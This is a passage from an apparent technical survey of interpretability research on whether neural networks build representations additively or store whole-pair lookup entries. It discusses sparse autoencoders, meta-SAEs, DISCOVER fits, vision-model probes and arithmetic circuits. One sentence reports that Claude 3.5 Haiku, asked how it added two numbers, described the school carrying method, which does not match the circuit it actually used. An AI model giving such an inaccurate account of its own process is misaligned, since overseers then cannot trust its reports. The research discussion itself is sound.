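The toy result may not hold for larger grids. A 2×2 grid has as many components as pairs, but in a 100×100 grid, pairs far outnumber components and each pair is rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the components there. One commenter recalled a similar experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings recovered the original features perfectly.

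Till had proposed a penalty for latents whose directions are not orthogonal. The penalty didn't help in the toy network, where the diagonal directions are just as orthogonal as the component directions. In a quick test on a one-layer language model, a commenter found that such a penalty reduced a reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, but the test didn't show that the resulting latents were components.

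### "The" in mathematics

In text, each position holds exactly one token but often has several contexts, such as a language, a topic and a style. Encoding one token with *q* contexts takes *q* active latents if each latent represents a token-context pair, and *q* + 1 if each represents a single token or context, so sparsity favours the pairs.

Bricken and colleagues found many such latents. One of their dictionaries had more than a hundred that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one for "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary with 16,384 latents had separate ones for "the" in texts on machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation, among other subjects. They call this *feature splitting*, and note that latents can also merge as the dictionary grows.

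Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a large set of very specific features with similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarizes them coarsely. Till proposes instead that the model has components such as "the token is *the*" and "the topic is algebra", and that a larger SAE has room for more combinations of these. Bricken and colleagues also mention that token-in-context latents might be a family with two parameters, a token and a context.

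The split latents have different effects on the model's predictions. The machine-learning latent makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word, and the algebra latent does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". This is compatible with both explanations. In a one-layer model, a direction's effect on the next-word scores is nearly linear, so if "the" raises the scores of nouns and the algebra context raises those of algebraic terms, their sum will raise the scores of algebraic nouns such as "quotient" most.

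A better test would be whether switching from machine learning to algebra changes the vector for "the" in the same way as the vector for "a". Equal changes would support an additive code, while a difference would show an interaction, which is plausible in this layer because its ReLU neurons can respond to combinations of tokens.

Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, but the others were rarely interpretable. The interpretable context latents therefore depend on what the model learned, though this control can't show whether the model learned them as pairs or as components.

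### Decomposing the dictionary

If the grid's 16 pair latents come from an additive code, each latent's direction is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A second SAE trained on these directions could rebuild all 16 from eight entries, using two for each. Leask and colleagues call this second SAE a *meta-SAE* and its entries *meta-latents*.

A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents broke down the 49,152 latents of an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It used four meta-latents per latent on average. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

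To check such breakdowns, Leask and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-4o-mini, descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would average 20%. The four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. For a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, we would expect the best four of 2,304 random directions to explain less than a tenth. The latents' directions therefore have a lot in common, but not necessarily because the network adds components. Latents for related people could cluster around a shared direction, and a meta-latent at the centre of the cluster would then explain part of each one. The remaining 45% could contain interactions,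 missing components or details specific to one latent.

The meta-SAE's size also matters because, with as many meta-latents as latents, it could copy each latent's direction and use only one meta-latent at a time, which would bring back the original problem. Its meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations, so both methods find much the same smaller dictionary. This similarity does not establish whether that dictionary contains the network's own components.

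Larger dictionaries also add new information. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including one that responded to "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced the error. Other latents could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE, and some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as we would expect if they were combinations.

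### Adding products to the decoder

An ordinary SAE decoder can only add directions. If the vector for "Starbucks" differs from the sum of "star" and "coffee", the SAE must either give Starbucks its own latent or leave the difference as an error. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, therefore added products of activation values:

x̂ = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ* + Σ *fᵢfⱼpᵢⱼ*,

along with similar terms for triples. The vector *pᵢⱼ* contributes only when latents *i* and *j* are both active, so it can represent the interaction residual while the two latents remain components. Storing a separate *pᵢⱼ* for every pair of 16,384 latents would be impractical. They built all these vectors from a small number of shared directions, typically 64, which added about 3% to the size of the SAE for GPT-2 Small.

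Koromilas and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the strength of a learned interaction and how often its two latents occurred together. They contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of activation values in an ordinary SAE. But covariance depends directly on joint occurrence, whereas they calculated interaction strength from the decoder's weights. Random weights would also give a correlation near zero, so the low correlation alone doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful.

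GPT-4o-mini rated 8,550 of 70,000 interactions, or 12%, as very good matches for a combination of their two concepts. Interpreting the 12% requires knowing what share of arbitrary pairs of latents would have received the same rating.

In their steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues added the sum of two directions, *dᵢ* + *dⱼ*, to GPT-2's activations, without a product term. For example, they added the directions for "Canada" and "oil" and checked whether the model became more likely to name the Keystone pipeline. Directions from PolySAE worked better than those from an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. PolySAE's product terms may have made the component directions cleaner during training, but the steering edit didn't include those terms, so its success is evidence for additive structure.

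The products reduced the reconstruction error in only 3 of 12 combinations of model and SAE type. We might expect them to do so more often if interactions made up a large part of the activations, but the ordinary SAEs may already have covered the important interactions with dedicated latents, or 64 shared directions may have been too few to describe them.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, measured the contribution of products more directly. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's errors from its active latents. This reduced the error by 23%. About 95% of the correction came from further weighted sums, which involve no interaction between latents, and only 5% came from products. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE could learn some of what these sums corrected.

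The small remainder can still influence the network's behaviour. Claflin found a direction in the product part whose effect on word choice depended on the combination of formality and emotion (*p* = 0.027). But he had selected it from 7,500 candidates for its sensitivity to the same two properties and tested only one model, so the result needs repeating.

### Latents whose value matters

Researchers often describe a latent by the inputs that activate it, which assumes that only whether it is active matters. *Order by Scale* presents evidence from a small transformer that activations can also encode the order of two items through the relative sizes of their components. For example, with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the sequence AB could be encoded as 2A + B = (2, 1), and BA as A + 2B = (1, 2). Both sequences activate the latents for A and B, so a list of active latents would not distinguish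 them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) reports SAEs trained on such a model, which copies ordered pairs of items. One latent's value had a correlation of 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second, while the correlation was below 0.004 for 98% of the latents. Scaling that one latent made the model swap 49.8% of its outputs, and 77.8% of those for which the latent was active.

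This binding code differs in kind from slot matrices. If each position has its own slot, an SAE is likely to learn two latents for every item, as with the echo features in the section on binding. If the magnitudes encode the order, one latent per item may be enough, provided that we look at its activation value.

### Interpreting a pair latent

If an SAE has a latent for blue squares, then one weighted sum and a ReLU can separate blue squares from its other training inputs. Blue squares were probably also common enough to justify an entry in the dictionary. Both can be true whether the network uses an additive code or a lookup table, and on the grid, a large SAE could produce the same 16 pair latents for either.

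The latents' directions can still differ. Multiplying each direction by its latent's average activation restores the length that the training constraint removed. We can then treat the results as 16 pair vectors, compute their additive share, and run the held-out-pair test from the previous section.

A high score would show that the pair latents have component structure, but an SAE can discard evidence against an additive code. If its dictionary contains only colours and shapes, a small interaction residual goes into the reconstruction error, and the latents look more additive than the network is. Using the latents to find concepts worth labelling, then measuring the additive share on the original activations, is therefore safer.

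Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be tested on networks whose encoding is already known. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes one such network, a two-layer transformer trained to retrieve facts like "Alice lives in Paris". Its first layer writes an approximately additive combination of entity and relation, which the second layer uses as an address to find the answer. An SAE with a separate latent for every entity–relation pair could reconstruct these addresses well without revealing the additive rule that produces them.

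## Compositional codes found in trained language and vision models

A sparse autoencoder is used to find concepts without assuming any rule for combining them, whereas DISCOVER, a method from McCoy and colleagues, assumes a tensor-product code. DISCOVER fits this code to a trained network's activations, then replaces those activations with the fitted vectors. If the network's answers stay correct, the fitted code has captured what the later layers need.

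### Replacing activations with a formula

The simplest case is a small recurrent network trained to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector alone. To apply DISCOVER, we choose a set of roles, such as each letter's position from the left. We then fit one vector per letter, one vector per role, and a matrix and constant that map the sum of the letter-role tensor products to an activation vector. The fit minimises the squared distance between these activation vectors and the encoder's. Finally, we give the decoder the fitted activation vectors in place of the encoder's and count how often it reverses the whole list correctly.

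The result depends on the choice of roles. When each role specified a letter's position from both ends, such as "first from the left and third from the right", accuracy was at least 99.98% in all ten networks that McCoy and colleagues trained. Using only positions from the right worked nearly as well, but using only positions from the left worked poorly, which makes sense for a reversal task. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, also failed.

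Two-ended positions also worked for copying and interleaving lists, and for three other architectures. Average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% in the other. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours gives 729 roles instead of 21, but it did worse in every combination, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain why two-ended positions worked.

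A good fit shows that some tensor-product code is sufficient, but not which one the network uses. Two-ended positions include the position from the left, so they would also fit a network that uses only positions from the left. Slot matrices and entry-by-entry multiplication are special cases of the formula, so a good DISCOVER fit doesn't distinguish them from other binding codes.

### The full stop in seven language models

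Language models represent a sentence across many vectors. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector for the full stop, because the full stop is the first token whose vector can depend on the whole sentence. They studied Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, at five depths each.

They first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector. It was always right for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually got more than 85% of noun lists and more than 50% of complex sentences right, counting only word-for-word matches. They then gave this decoder the formula's vectors. Its accuracy stayed perfect for the simple sentences and, for the lists, was close to its accuracy with the real vectors.

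The decoder was trained on the real vectors, but for complex sentences it did better with the formula's. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models use the code but implement it imprecisely, and that the formula removes the noise. However, the formula also has an unfair advantage. It receives the correct words as input, so it can encode each one at its usual strength, even where the model's own vector has partly lost it.

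### Swapping components in GPT-OSS

The decoder for the full stop was not part of the language model, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses the code. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced every token vector that varied with the input, in all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and let the model answer. They did this on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting English sentences.

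The best roles specified both a word's position and the position of the token whose vector contained it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, within the object noun". With these roles, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's on every task.

The formula also made component swaps possible. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. To make this swap, the researchers subtracted the fitted vector for "3 in this position" from every token vector that should contain it, and added the one for "8 in this position". They tried 31 types of swap, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Here are some of the types:

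| Swap | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Exchange two numbers in an expression | 97.8% |
| Change an element of a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
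| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other types must have done worse.

Changing a word usually worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's token. Moving a word worked much less well under the same restriction, so GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure over later tokens.

A further experiment checked whether the moves depended on grammar or only on word order. Take these two sentences:

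- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" in front of "librarian" shifts the word from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but changes the grammar of each differently. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. For this kind of sentence, each edit worked 100% of the time on its own sentence and never on the other. The difference was smaller for relative clauses, where an edit meant for the other sentence worked up to 61% of the time.

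These results don't rule out a lookup table, because the researchers swapped word-position pairs. If GPT-OSS stored an unrelated vector for every pair and added them up, DISCOVER could learn those vectors and swap them just as successfully. The swaps show that the model uses a sum of pair vectors, but not that it builds each pair vector from components.

### Withholding word-position pairs from the fit

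McCoy and colleagues tested this by holding out pairs. In the letter experiments, for example, they fitted DISCOVER to data that never had C in third place, although it included C in other places and other letters in third place. The network under study had trained without this restriction, so it had a working vector for every pair. DISCOVER can predict the vector for the missing pair only if that vector follows from the vectors for "C" and "third".

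A fair baseline has to account for correct guesses. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fit was made without data on A, C or D in these positions. It can place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to fill them, so a random guess is right one time in six. With *n* withheld pairs in a list, the chance is 1/*n*!. That is 100% for a single withheld pair, so the test is informative only with two or more. The baseline is deliberately generous because it assumes that the fit can convey which letters are present even when it can't place them.

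The researchers checked the method on two networks whose codes they had chosen. One encoder used a tensor-product code with random weights. The other assigned a random vector to every letter-position pair and added up the vectors for the pairs in a list. The researchers kept both encoders fixed while a decoder learned to copy lists from their vectors, so that training couldn't introduce regularity into the table of random vectors. Both networks copied lists with over 99% accuracy.

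When the fit included all pairs, DISCOVER worked well on both the tensor-product encoder and the encoder designed as a lookup table. A high score on pairs included in the fit is therefore weak evidence for composition. When the researchers withheld pairs from the fit, DISCOVER still worked on the tensor-product encoder but failed completely on the lookup table.

The fit itself can also cause failure, because with enough dimensions the formula can imitate a table even if the network is compositional. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty that encourages the fit to leave dimensions unused. For each dimension, the penalty treats all the words' values as a vector, then adds up the lengths of these vectors. They penalized the role vectors in a similar way.

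The penalty made a large difference in some cases:

| Activations | Withheld pairs per example | Guessing | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop in Gemma, Llama and OLMo | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86–90% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, Python code | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, rewriting sentences (three tasks) | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |

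These figures slightly overstate performance because the researchers used the same examples to choose the strength of the penalty. They then ran the final tests on other withheld pairs. In the middle layer of all seven language models, accuracy was well above chance for both lists and sentences, though in the first layer it was sometimes no better than chance. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic, and the letter networks passed in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture.

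The failure on arithmetic may be due more to the test than to GPT-OSS. The researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each position, and the remaining seven may be too few to determine how the model represents digits there. The lists, by contrast, drew on 300 nouns.

The other network on which the fit failed was a standard Transformer trained to interleave letters. This failure is puzzling because the fit had perfectly reconstructed the same network's lists when they contained two withheld pairs with the letters B and E. The outcome must therefore depend on which letters the researchers withheld, or how many.

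This is the best evidence so far that large language models build vectors for word-position pairs from reusable parts. But the predicted vectors only had to be good enough for a decoder to choose the right word, so they could miss a small part that is specific to the pair. McCoy and colleagues conclude only that the networks don't rely *solely* on separate pair vectors, which may exist alongside the composed ones. Their tasks also favour composition, because a simple program could solve all of them. And a network that composes its vectors for familiar pairs may still fail on new ones (see the section on training).

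### What generalisation would require of an image model

Colour and shape belong to the same object, so there are no positions to bind them to, and an additive code could be enough. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what an image model's vectors must look like if linear readouts for single concepts are to work on unseen combinations. They set three conditions:

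- *Divisibility*: for every combination, such as red and square, some vector exists that the readouts would classify that way.
- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classify all of them correctly.
- *Stability*: whichever permitted subset we train on, the readouts assign the same probabilities to every input.

Uselis and colleagues prove that vectors meeting all three conditions must be additive, and that the step between two values of one concept must be orthogonal to the step between two values of any other concept. For example, the step from red to blue must be orthogonal to the step from square to circle. The vectors for red and blue can be at any angle to each other.

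An example shows why additivity is not enough. Let the pair vectors be

- red square (0, 0) and blue square (2, 0)
- red circle (1.5, 2) and blue circle (3.5, 2)

This code is additive because the step from red to blue is (2, 0) for both shapes. But the step from square to circle is (1.5, 2), which is not at right angles to the step from red to blue.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on the standard classification loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, halfway between the closest points of the two groups. If we train a colour readout on every object except the blue circle, this boundary also puts the blue circle on the correct side. If we instead leave out the red circle, the closest points are the red square and the blue square, so the boundary is the vertical line x = 1. The red circle, at x = 1.5, falls on the blue side. Moving the circles to (0, 2) and (2,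 2) makes the steps orthogonal, and the boundary is then the same whichever object we leave out.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each and readouts trained on a fixed image encoder. For *k* concepts, the permitted subsets are either all those with 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all those containing one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in one concept. The converse also holds in this setting, so additive vectors with orthogonal steps guarantee generalisation.

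These conditions are much stricter than the usual meaning of generalisation. In practice, an encoder trains once on one data set, and nobody requires the probabilities to be identical for every possible subset. A probe can also work perfectly on new combinations even when the code is not exactly additive, as the 2×2 grid in the section on tests showed. The claim in the paper's title is therefore true only under the paper's own definition of compositional generalisation.

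Uselis and colleagues also prove that readouts for *k* concepts need at least *k* dimensions, however many values each concept has. Two dimensions can be enough for our grid if colours lie along one axis and shapes along the other. We then have to give each colour its own readout and pick the colour with the highest score, because a single threshold can't isolate a colour in the middle of the line.

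### How additive image models are

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing image models come to this ideal. The models included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images systematically varied several properties. One set, dSprites, varies shape, size, colour, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

They kept only the directions that linear probes for these properties use, rescaled them so that no direction dominated, and computed an additive fit. The fit explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The ranges overlap, but every model was above the baseline on each data set.

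About half the variance in these directions is therefore additive. The figure would probably differ for the full activation vectors, which also contain information unrelated to the chosen properties.

The steps were partly orthogonal. Steps for different properties had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Steps for the same property had an average similarity of about 0.54.

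To compare additivity with generalisation, the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations not in the training data. On all three main data sets, models with a better additive fit had higher accuracy. The pattern held when the researchers trained the probes on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations.

This fits the theory, but the two measurements are not independent. The additive fit uses only the directions that the probes found, so a poor probe could lower both the fit and the accuracy. Models that are better overall may also score higher on both. To show that additivity itself helps, we would need to change how additive a model is while keeping everything else the same.

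### Vector arithmetic in part of an activation

The choice of directions matters in language models too. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the parallelogram rule on word vectors from Llama 2 7B, with sums such as

Athens − Greece + China = Beijing.

This is a grid with two rows, one for countries and one for capitals. The nearest word to the result was correct 47% of the time with the model's full activation vectors, and 80% of the time after the researchers kept mainly the information about meaning.

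Feucht and colleagues built this filter from attention heads, without fitting it to the analogies. Earlier work had identified heads that copy the meaning of a word from one place in a text to another. Each head multiplies an activation vector by fixed matrices to extract what it copies. The researchers added up these matrices for 80 heads and multiplied the word vectors by the sum. For capitals, the arithmetic was then as accurate as the model itself when prompted with five examples. Using all the heads instead was less effective on most tasks.

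A different set of heads copies the exact spelling of words. Their matrices worked better for sums such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either set, but plural verbs worked only with the spelling heads, perhaps because a verb's plural form reflects agreement more than meaning.

The filtered vectors needed only 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so a test on the full vector can miss an additive code that occupies a small part of it. This test was also stricter than many analogy tests because it didn't exclude the words in the sum from the possible answers. In many of the errors on present participles, the wrong answer was one of those words.

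An additive code can't represent some relations. For opposites, it would require possible − impossible to equal impossible − possible, which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Additive codes also did poorly on relations that map many words to one answer, such as a word's first letter. Finding an additive code for countries and capitals is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents other relations.

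### Predicting errors from the angles between components

If a model builds pairs from components, the components' vectors should help predict which pairs it gets wrong. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such predictions without running the model on the combined task.

Overlapping directions are hard to separate when activations contain noise. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the shortest readout that recovers one and ignores the other has length 1/sin θ, and it amplifies noise by the same factor. This factor is 1 at 90 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees, and almost 6 at 10 degrees, where an exact readout still exists but noise easily disrupts it.

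For each component vector in a combination, they add up the absolute cosines between it and the others, then divide by the total number of vectors. The largest result is the combination's *compositional interference* score. For two vectors, the score is half the absolute cosine between them.

Lu and colleagues first trained small Transformers on SCAN, a set of artificial commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". They varied network size and the share of possible commands in the training data, from 4% to 80%. Every network that neither failed almost completely nor solved almost everything was less accurate on commands with higher interference. They checked that neither command length nor how often words occurred together in training explained this.

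They then tested two-step questions, such as "birth year of the author of *1984*". For this example, they took one vector from the question about the author of *1984* and another from the question about George Orwell's birth year. They used only examples where the model could answer both questions separately. The raw vectors mostly reflected the type of prompt, so they subtracted each type's average before measuring angles. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B was −0.855. OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results.

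There would be no reason to expect this correlation if the model used a lookup table with unrelated vectors for each pair. But the correlation is across groups, which averages away much of the variation between individual questions. The angle could also reflect something else that makes questions hard, such as two steps on similar topics. A stronger test would be to change the angle between two components and check whether the error rate changes.

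The method also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. To predict whether a model could name the capital of Spain in Spanish, for example, Lu and colleagues compared the vector for the English question with the main directions of variation in Spanish text. The interference score predicted errors better than the baseline for every language in Llama 3.2 3B, but it failed for Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers suggest that Qwen was trained on so much Chinese text that it may store some facts directly in Chinese, without combining a language-neutral fact with a language.

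## Whole-pair codes found in trained language models

A model can compose a pair only if a rule leads from the parts to the whole. No rule leads from "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball, so a language model that correctly outputs Michael Jordan's sport must have stored something about the full name. Researchers have also found signs that models store combinations for adding numbers, where a rule does exist, and for questions that they could answer in two steps but apparently answer in one.

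### The table for 6 + 9

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of the model's neurons from their input, so its latents can replace the neurons when tracing how one step leads to the next.

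For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the simplified circuit has two paths:

- Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5".
- Latents for the approximate sizes of the numbers activate one for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates "the sum is about 92".

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the circuit it used.

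Lindsey and colleagues call the pair latents "lookup table" features and conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for single digits. If order doesn't matter, that table has 55 entries, while a table for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would have 5,050. The model therefore needs far fewer entries because it handles the last digit and the approximate size separately.

The companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, also on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explains why the circuit needs an intermediate step. The "=" token receives information about both numbers, and a neuron or latent there first takes a weighted sum of that information. By the diagonal argument, if it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single neuron can detect "the sum is 5" directly. Latents for particular pairs solve this problem in the same way as separate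 neurons for black circles and white triangles. However, the argument shows only that some nonlinear step must come first, and a lookup table is one of several options.

To test the circuit, the researchers set groups of latents to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91. The first answer has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6, but the same substitution in the second test would suggest 92, from 6 + 6. *Circuit Tracing* warns against reading much into such patterns. Suppressing the pair latents spread the answers over a range of 5.

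The latent for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a column of costs, $26,880 came just before $35,820, which is roughly 26 + 9 in thousands. The latent was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, consistent with a lookup table in which 9 + 9 gives a last digit of 8.

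Pair latents can also supply an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the latents for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but when other latents indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 latents also help produce 27. The model therefore doesn't need a separate addition table for each context. It is uncertain how widely the model reuses these entries, because the examples were selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

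### Addition on a circle

A compositional rule can produce the same last digits by adding angles on a circle. Each digit *n* is at 36*n* degrees, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5.

A network can add the angles using the coordinates of the two points:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

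The four products on the right are the entries of the tensor product of (cos α, sin α) and (cos β, sin β). This is the binding formula with two-entry component vectors. It gives the result for every pair using ten digit vectors and one fixed matrix.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned this method for modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. A single circle is imprecise, because if the right answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also get high scores. The network therefore uses several circles that turn at different rates.

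*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B adds hours, days or months, it first computes an ordinary base-10 sum from periodic features and then converts the sum to a cycle of 24, 7 or 12. The paper traced the addition to 28 neurons. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), these neurons are all in layer 18 and have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting them to zero lowers the model's accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 23.6%.

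Twenty-eight neurons are too few for each of 55 digit pairs to have its own, which is evidence against a one-neuron-per-pair table in Llama, though Claude may work differently. Llama's neurons could still store a table in superposition, but their regular periods are what we would expect from circular representations.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on addition into studies that find algorithms such as the circle method and studies that find a "bag of heuristics". The two groups may partly describe the same mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* interprets its latents as high- and low-precision versions of the circle method, but acknowledges that the latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. However, some important latents respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, a pattern that periods can't describe.

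Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders are biased toward one latent per pair, and some of their latents have no noticeable effect by themselves. In one dictionary for Llama, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found 87 latents related to addition. Removing all of them reduced accuracy to 30.6%, but those that matched individual neurons less closely had no noticeable effect individually, even when the researchers subtracted them at four times their normal strength. The researchers suspect that these latents are artifacts of incomplete training. According to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a transcoder has limited room to depart from the model's real mechanism because it must match the model's activations at every step, but clear examples of such departures exist.

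The change from 1995 to 1998 shows that Claude's latent for 6 and 9 affects the answer, but not that the model stores a table, because replacing one point on a circle with another would have the same result. The evidence for a table therefore comes from dictionary latents and behaviour after edits, with no direct evidence from neurons or the geometry of the activations.

A held-out-pair test could overturn the claim that the model uses a lookup table. We would record the neurons that do the adding, fit the circle rule to their activations on every digit pair except 6 and 9, and use it to predict their activations on that pair. The test has to use the neurons' activations rather than their combined output, because the output follows the sum whether the model uses a table or the circle rule. For example, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both have to produce a last digit of 5. If the predictions are accurate,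 the table is a feature of the transcoder, not the model.

### Names and compound words

The case for stored entries is stronger when the answer is arbitrary. If a model represented names as sums of first-name and last-name vectors, a linear readout that selects Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players would, by the diagonal argument, also select at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. With thousands of athletes, such errors would be hard to avoid, so the model needs something specific to whole names.

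Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for entries of this kind using linear probes restricted to a few neurons. In the early layers of the Pythia language models, individual neurons responded to many unrelated word combinations, but several neurons together could distinguish a compound such as "social security" from other uses of its two words. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, with many compounds sharing the same neurons.

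Such probes are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023. Hänni and colleagues later proved that a wide layer with random weights also makes combinations readable, so a probe for "social" followed by "security" could succeed even if the model had no entry for the phrase. To show that the model has such an entry, we would need to compare the probes with those for a randomly weighted model, and to show that removing the neurons' joint signal changes what the model predicts after the compound.

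In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found that the early layers combine the tokens of a name, and that a linear probe can then read the sport from the name's last token. But they couldn't explain what the individual neurons contributed. They also argued that looking up arbitrary facts may involve no meaningful intermediate steps.

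*Circuit Tracing* used more recent tools to examine how an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". A latent in the first layer already responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan". Many other latents also contribute, including some for "Michael", some for other celebrities, and some that respond to unrelated things. One is more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. This resembles the shared neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described, and it means that no single latent is the table entry for Michael Jordan.

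The circuit has two parallel paths, one from the name to basketball and one from "plays the sport of" to sports in general. Suppressing the latents for either the name or the sport greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group of latents. The model therefore combines a fact about the person with a signal that the answer should be a sport, instead of storing an answer to the whole question. The "basketball" component can also be reused for other players, so only the step from a particular name to that component is arbitrary.

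We should be cautious about using cross-layer transcoders to study memorised facts. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of a paper on their failures, they fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest case, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

We could test the stored-name reading by measuring the model's basketball score, before conversion to probabilities, for Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the first two scores had the same sum as the last two, and this held for many other sets of names built the same way, the model would be adding separate evidence from first and last names. The latent for "Michael Jordan" could then be a product of the dictionary's bias.

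In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested whether models collect the meaning of a multi-token word in one vector. They merged the activations of each word's tokens at a chosen layer, then ran the remaining layers. Merging should do little harm if the tokens already function as a unit. The models had to name a word from its definition, and each was tested only on examples it had originally answered correctly.

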